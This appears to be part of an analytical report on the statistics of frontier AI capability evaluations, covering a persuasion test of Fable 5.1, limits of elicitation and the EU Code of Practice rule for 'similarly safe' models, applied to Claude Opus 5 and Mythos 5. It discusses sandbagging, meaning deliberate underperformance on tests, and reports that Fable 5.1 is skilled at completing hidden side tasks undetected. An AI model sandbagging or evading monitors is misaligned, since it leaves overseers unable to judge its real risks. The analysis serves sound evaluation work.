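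Anthropic tested a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests. The model ran campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media, in two scenarios. Each score is out of 32 and is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Model | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
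| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Fable 5.1's scores were within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic did not conclude from this that the model had reached Tier 2, because the test appeared to be saturated and Claude models played the targets of the campaigns. Tier 2 is defined partly by effects on real people.

The second reason is the better one. People may be harder to deceive than simulated users, but they may also be easier, and only a test with people could settle it. Saturation is a poor reason for reassurance. A score close to the maximum shows that the model can do nearly everything in the test, but not how much more it can do, so it is no evidence that the model is *below* the threshold.

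How to treat a model after an inconclusive test depends on whether it is presumed safe or dangerous. Anthropic did not believe that Fable 5.1 had "conclusively surpassed" Tier 2, which amounts to requiring proof of danger. For the first weapons threshold, however, it treats a model as dangerous when the evidence is unclear. Applying that rule here would mean treating Fable 5.1 as a Tier 2 model until a better test showed otherwise. This may make little practical difference, since the fully trained model refused these tasks and Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a new test.

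The small number of attempts adds some uncertainty, which we can bound without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. With eight independent attempts, the chance that the true median is below the second-lowest score is at most 9/256, or 3.5%. So if the second-lowest score is in the Tier 2 range, noise between attempts is unlikely to explain the result.

### What no interval covers

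A confidence interval accounts for noise but not for incomplete *elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Someone who wants to misuse a model may get results the testers never saw by finding better prompts, adding tools, spending more on computing or fine-tuning the model.

Collecting more data does little to protect against weak elicitation. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 30% of 200 tasks. The upper bound is 35.3%, so we can conclude that the model is below the threshold unless the test understates its ability by more than 14.7 points. With 2,000 tasks and the same score, the upper bound is 31.7% and this allowance grows to 18.3 points, a gain of only 3.6 points from ten times as many tasks. If developers reported this allowance, readers could judge whether an error that large was plausible.

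There is little evidence on how far a test may underestimate what a model can do, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure. OpenAI tries to imitate a capable adversary by using the model's highest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses, but it still treats any one attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls elicitation "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.

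Results from ordinary benchmarks suggest that the error varies widely. In the experiments of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, choosing the best prompt raised scores by only 1 to 3 points. In Singh's example, a different rule for extracting answers raised one model's score by 33 points on the same outputs. That is strictly a scoring error, but it hides ability in the same way. On one measure of a test in the Opus 5 card, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 switched order when the models were given more time and the graded results of earlier attempts. A five-point allowance could therefore be more than enough for one test and far too small for another.

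A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose it fails on purpose in a share $h$ of the attempts in which it could have succeeded. If the upper bound from the test is $U$, the bound on its real success rate is

$$\frac{U}{1-h}.$$

After eight failures in eight attempts, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 31% if it was trying throughout, and 62% if it deliberately failed half of the attempts it would otherwise have passed. If it deliberately failed all of those, the test gives no bound.

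Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging by Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring can miss sandbagging. The Fable 5.1 card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

If a model can sandbag and tends to do so, OpenAI's framework allows testers either to find a way of eliciting the ability anyway or to use a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored if it had tried. This bound requires an estimate of $h$, but testers can't tell from the test results which failures were deliberate.

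## Showing that a new model is no more capable than one already assessed

A developer can also compare a new model with an older one instead of a fixed threshold. If the developer has assessed the older model thoroughly and judged its risks acceptable, and the new model is no more capable, the new one should not need the same expensive assessment. Errors that affect both models equally cancel in the comparison, including some of the error from weak elicitation. But the argument depends on the older assessment being right, and "no more capable" is a non-inferiority claim with the direction reversed, which takes a lot of data to establish.

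### The rule in the EU Code of Practice

Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) contains a rule based on this argument. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that signed the code. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model can qualify under the rule for cyberattack risk but not for biological weapons risk.

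The older model must be a *safe reference model*. It must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, with the report received by the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model, a condition that counts as met under the Code if the developer built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

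A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions.

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, its scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
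3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

Qualifying lifts several duties, mostly ones that let outsiders check the developer's work.

| Duty | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Lifted |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Lifted |
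| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Lifted if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the report | Lifted |
| Report to the AI Office on release | Kept |
| Written justification of the comparison, and of the lack of outside evaluators | Kept |

Campos illustrates the purpose with the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. Once the developer has shown that the large model is safe and has applied similar safeguards to the other two, it should have little extra work to do for them.

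The Code doesn't give a number for "negligible". Neither does METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company policies that repeats the condition almost word for word. The template would also let the developer run lighter evaluations of its own, an exemption that the Code doesn't state explicitly.

### Two readings of the benchmark condition

Any such test has to allow for some error, because noise alone would almost always put an equally capable new model ahead on at least one of ten benchmarks. Evaluators still have to decide which way that allowance should work.

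Let $\delta_k$ be the new model's true score minus the reference model's on benchmark $k$, so that a positive value means the new model is more capable, and let $d_k$ be the reported difference. On the lenient reading, the new model passes unless it is significantly better somewhere:

$$d_k - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_k \le 0 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

On the strict reading, the developer declares a margin $m_k$ beforehand and must show that any increase is smaller than that:

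$$d_k + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}_k < m_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The lenient rule starts from the assumption that the new model is no more capable, and the strict rule starts from the assumption that it is more capable. The table shows how often a model would pass each rule on one benchmark, assuming a discordance rate of 15% and, for the strict rule, a two-point margin.

| Items | Lenient, models equal | Lenient, new model 4 points better | Strict, models equal | Strict, new model 4 points better |
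|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 73% | 13% | 2% |
| 200 | 95% | 57% | 18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 50% | below 1% |
| 2,300 | 95% | below 1% | 80% | below 1% |

With 200 items, the lenient rule passes a model that is truly four points better more than half the time. The chance of passing falls to 5% only when the model is nearly nine points better. The lenient rule therefore has an undeclared margin, which widens as the number of items falls. The strict rule gives a model that is two or more points better at most a 5% chance of passing, but it needs about 2,300 items to pass an equally capable model 80% of the time.

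With several benchmarks, the strict rule is an intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing, but it loses power. For an equally capable model to have an 80% chance of passing on all ten of ten independent benchmarks, each benchmark would need about 5,000 items.

The lenient rule has the opposite problem, since the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of benchmarks. Bonferroni's correction would be the wrong remedy, because it would raise the chance of missing a four-point increase on any one 200-item benchmark from 57% to 87%.

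### Which reading fits the Code

The best guide is a paragraph after the three conditions, which requires developers to account for measurement error and missing information "by incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin" when they assess benchmark scores and other differences. A safety margin should make a model harder to clear when the measurements are poor. The strict rule does this because a larger standard error raises the upper bound, whereas the lenient rule makes a model easier to clear as the standard error grows.

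Other parts of the Code also support the strict reading. The benchmarks must meet its general standard for evaluations, and its glossary lists large enough samples and statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. A 200-item test has only a 43% chance of detecting a four-point increase. The phrase itself also slightly favours the strict reading, because "negligible" describes the margin of error. On the lenient reading, the difference only has to lie within the margin of error, so a lead of up to 4.5 points on those 200 items would count as no significant increase.

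There is also a reasonable case for the lenient reading. The Code asks for light-weight benchmarks, and ten tests of 5,000 items each are hardly light-weight. Many tests for dangerous abilities have a few hundred items at most, because experts have to write them. The Code also calls for effort proportionate to the risk and says that developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. If an equally capable model almost never qualified, a rule for "similarly safe" models would in practice cover only safer ones. And a developer that knows of a dangerous new ability can't use the rule, whatever the benchmark scores are.

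In the case Campos describes, though, the strict rule requires relatively few benchmark items. If the new model is truly five points worse than the reference, about 190 items give 80% power on one benchmark, and about 400 items each are enough for ten. The rule requires large numbers of items only when the two models are about equally capable, which is when a mistake is most likely.

Repeated runs would also reduce the number of items needed. If two-thirds of the 15% discordance came from run-to-run noise, ten runs per item for each model would cut the requirement for one benchmark from 2,300 items to about 930. A five-point margin would cut it more, to about 370 items even with single runs. A developer who can justify a five-point margin should declare it. The AI Office could then dispute the margin, which it can't do when the allowance is hidden in the size of the test.

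The strict reading is therefore better, but the margin needs a basis. As the sentence about minor increases suggests, it should be the largest rise in the score that would not materially raise the risk. That depends on how close the reference model already is to a dangerous level. A two-point rise might be harmless if the reference model is far below the threshold but too large if it is only just below.

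Saturated benchmarks are not evidence that a new model is no more capable than the reference, because no model can score more than two points above a reference whose true score is 98%.

### Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic made this kind of argument for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, using Mythos 5 as the reference model, though it did so under its own policy rather than Appendix 2. It had tested Mythos 5 in June with expert panels and trials in which people planned projects with the model's help. It concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new biological or chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

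Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5 and omitted those that needed human participants. Its stated reason was that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since human trials might have shown otherwise. The automated results gave little sign that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5.

| Evidence | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Ahead, 0.59 to 0.56 |
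| Sequence design and prediction, eight attempts each | Comparable or slightly ahead |
| The same test with more time and graded earlier attempts | Slightly behind on all measures but one |
| A second prediction test, eight attempts in each of five conditions | Equal or ahead |
| Long autonomous design project | Neither of two runs completed, against one out of one |

#### What the test scores can bear

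If the test in the first row had 300 questions, and one model was right and the other wrong on 15% of them, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The bounds on Opus 5's lead would run from −0.7 to 6.7 points, so Opus 5 would pass the lenient rule but fail the strict one, even with a margin of six points.

Besides noise between questions, changes to the test software can affect the comparison. By September, Anthropic had updated its version of the test to support newer models' settings, and the order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. The company did not consider these changes meaningful, which is fair as a comment on the models, but the update moved the gap between them by seven points. The Code's safety margin should account for this shift, which an interval for either version of the test would leave out.

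With eight attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is half the standard deviation between attempts. If Opus 5 were truly better by one standard deviation, the test would miss the difference about 40% of the time. If the two models were equally capable, it would take about 50 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of showing that Opus 5 is better by less than half a standard deviation. Even then, results from a single task would be weak evidence about other tasks.

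The broadest comparison is an index that Anthropic calculates from dozens of benchmarks. Opus 5 scores 162.1, the highest value the company had measured, and Mythos 5 scores 161.3. The company calls them "statistically indistinguishable", which is lenient, because the upper bound on Opus 5's lead is about six points if the two published intervals are treated as independent. The index has risen 32 points since a June 2024 model, so six points is nearly five months of progress at that pace.

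(That bound is rough. The models share many benchmarks, which probably makes it too high. But the intervals come from refitting the index on random 80% subsets of the benchmarks, and such subsets overlap so much that the intervals are probably about half as wide as they should be.)

#### The three long runs

Anthropic based its case for ranking Opus 5 lower on other evidence. It argued that short, carefully prepared tests can miss abilities that matter in real research. It also said that Opus 5 tended to get lost in checking its own work and spent effort on details that didn't affect the result.

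The company illustrated this with a protein-design project in which a model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to produce 30 designs, planning and running the work by itself. Mythos 5 attempted it once and delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 attempted it twice, at different effort settings. One run dropped one of the project's main goals and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and went silent for its last eight hours.

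As a count of successes, this is very weak evidence. If the models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one of the three runs did, the successful run would have been Mythos 5's a third of the time. Opus 5's two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. Even if each model had been run three times, and Mythos 5 had succeeded every time and Opus 5 never, the result would only just have reached the 5% level.

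The runs carry more information than the count. Anthropic could see how Opus 5 failed and had seen the same behavior in other work, so a real weakness is quite likely, at least in the early snapshot.

The weakness might not protect anybody. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that a capable user would change the instructions, lower the effort setting or try again rather than watch the model idle for eight hours. Trying again is also cheaper and faster with Opus 5. Comparing the two models can't cancel out this elicitation problem, because it affects one model more than the other.

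#### The safeguards

Anthropic was already treating Opus 5 as able to help with *known* weapons, so it kept the protections it used for the earlier Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 had additional filters that restrict advanced biological research, because the company was concerned about new weapons. Thezvi asked why Fable 5 should need those filters if Opus 5 did not.

The two uses of the comparison need different evidence. To conclude that Opus 5 is below the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic needed to show that it was not much more capable than Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5 was itself below the threshold. To justify lighter safeguards for Opus 5, it needed to show that Opus 5 was *less* capable, which is an ordinary claim of superiority for Mythos 5 that the automated scores don't support. Without that claim, the difference in safeguards could be a problem under the Code's third condition.

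The ranking matters even more because, when Fable 5's additional filters block a request, the latest Opus model answers instead. If that rule still applied after July, Opus 5 would receive the requests that Anthropic had judged too risky for Fable 5.

Human trials might have helped to settle the ranking. The strongest sign of danger from Mythos 5 in this area came from an exercise in which biologists planned the defence of a crop against a disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Equally good groups would give that result a fifth of the time, so the exercise was far too small to compare two models precisely, but it tested the kind of help that the automated tests leave out.

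Later evidence supports the conclusion about the threshold more than it supports the ranking. In September, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, which it described as modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and Opus 5. This time it included human tests. Biology experts who had worked with both Mythos models rated 5.1 no better than Mythos 5, and none rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. If Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold, the less capable Opus 5 probably is too.

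#### Other risks

The comparison differs for other risks, which is a good reason for the Code to treat them separately. In a test of exploiting software flaws, Opus 5 built 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 built 132. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks, though the UK's AI Security Institute found the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

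On six automated tests of AI research, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three. On one of those three, Opus 5 sped up a training program 14-fold and Mythos 5 sped it up 8-fold, a gap that would be hard to dismiss as minor. The case is much clearer for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic says was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation in this area.

### Small increases over successive models

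If each new model is compared only with the one before it, small increases in capability can add up, as small losses can over successive drug trials. Suppose a developer uses the lenient rule with 200 new items each time, and each model is truly two points better than its predecessor. Each model has an 82% chance of passing, so five in a row would all pass 37% of the time, for a total rise of ten points. Compared directly with the original model, the fifth would pass less than 2% of the time. The strict rule limits the increase at each step but not the number of steps, so capability could still rise by almost ten points over five models.

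The Code largely prevents such chains by requiring a full assessment of the reference model. A developer might still argue that a model that qualifies as similarly safe is a valid reference for the next one, because every new model has to go through the assessment process in some form. But the Code elsewhere refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for such models. The natural conclusion is that a model has not completed the full process until the developer has done those parts as well.

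Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without assessment under the Code. This exception matters less as time passes, because a new model qualifies only if it is no more capable than one that is well over a year old.

A larger gap is that a full assessment can consist mostly of comparing the new model with the previous one. If a developer accepts each new frontier model because it is only slightly more capable than the last, the accepted level of capability rises even though every model was fully assessed. Requiring full assessments prevents this only if they measure each model against a fixed standard.

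Anthropic's practice in 2026 was fairly good. It wrote that it had based its conclusions about automated AI research for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on a bound inherited from a more capable model, and that it assessed Mythos 5 directly because Mythos 5 advanced the frontier. It repeated the human tests for Mythos 5.1 although the gains were modest. The experts scored that model on a scale with written definitions rather than only comparing it with its predecessor.

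These reference points are not very reliable, however. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that the model is probably below the threshold for new weapons, but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests and that only three rated its help with chemical weapons. It also criticises the lack of any outside assessment of these risks. With so few people, a small increase in capability from one model to the next would be hard to detect.

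Anthropic's own policy leaves more room than the Code does for capability to drift upward. Between its regular risk reports, the company promises a separate analysis of a newly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An analysis in a system card counts, so the baseline for comparison can rise with each release. The main check is that the company must publish a report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months.

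A mistake about a reference model also affects every model that relies on it. If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months under the Code to find another reference for each model that depended on it or to carry out the duties the developer had skipped. Those models don't automatically have to come off the market in the meantime, but the general duty to keep risks acceptable still applies.

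### Use and enforcement in 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no known public case of a developer invoking Appendix 2 or of the AI Office taking action over it. Campos had expected gradual enforcement, with visible effects on companies' practices by the middle of the year.

Developers may have used the rule even though no cases are public. A developer justifies its use of the rule in a report to the AI Office, which it need not publish, and qualifying under the rule removes the duty to publish even a summary. The Office can ask for detailed evaluation results, and if these include both models' answers to each item, it can calculate the upper bounds itself.
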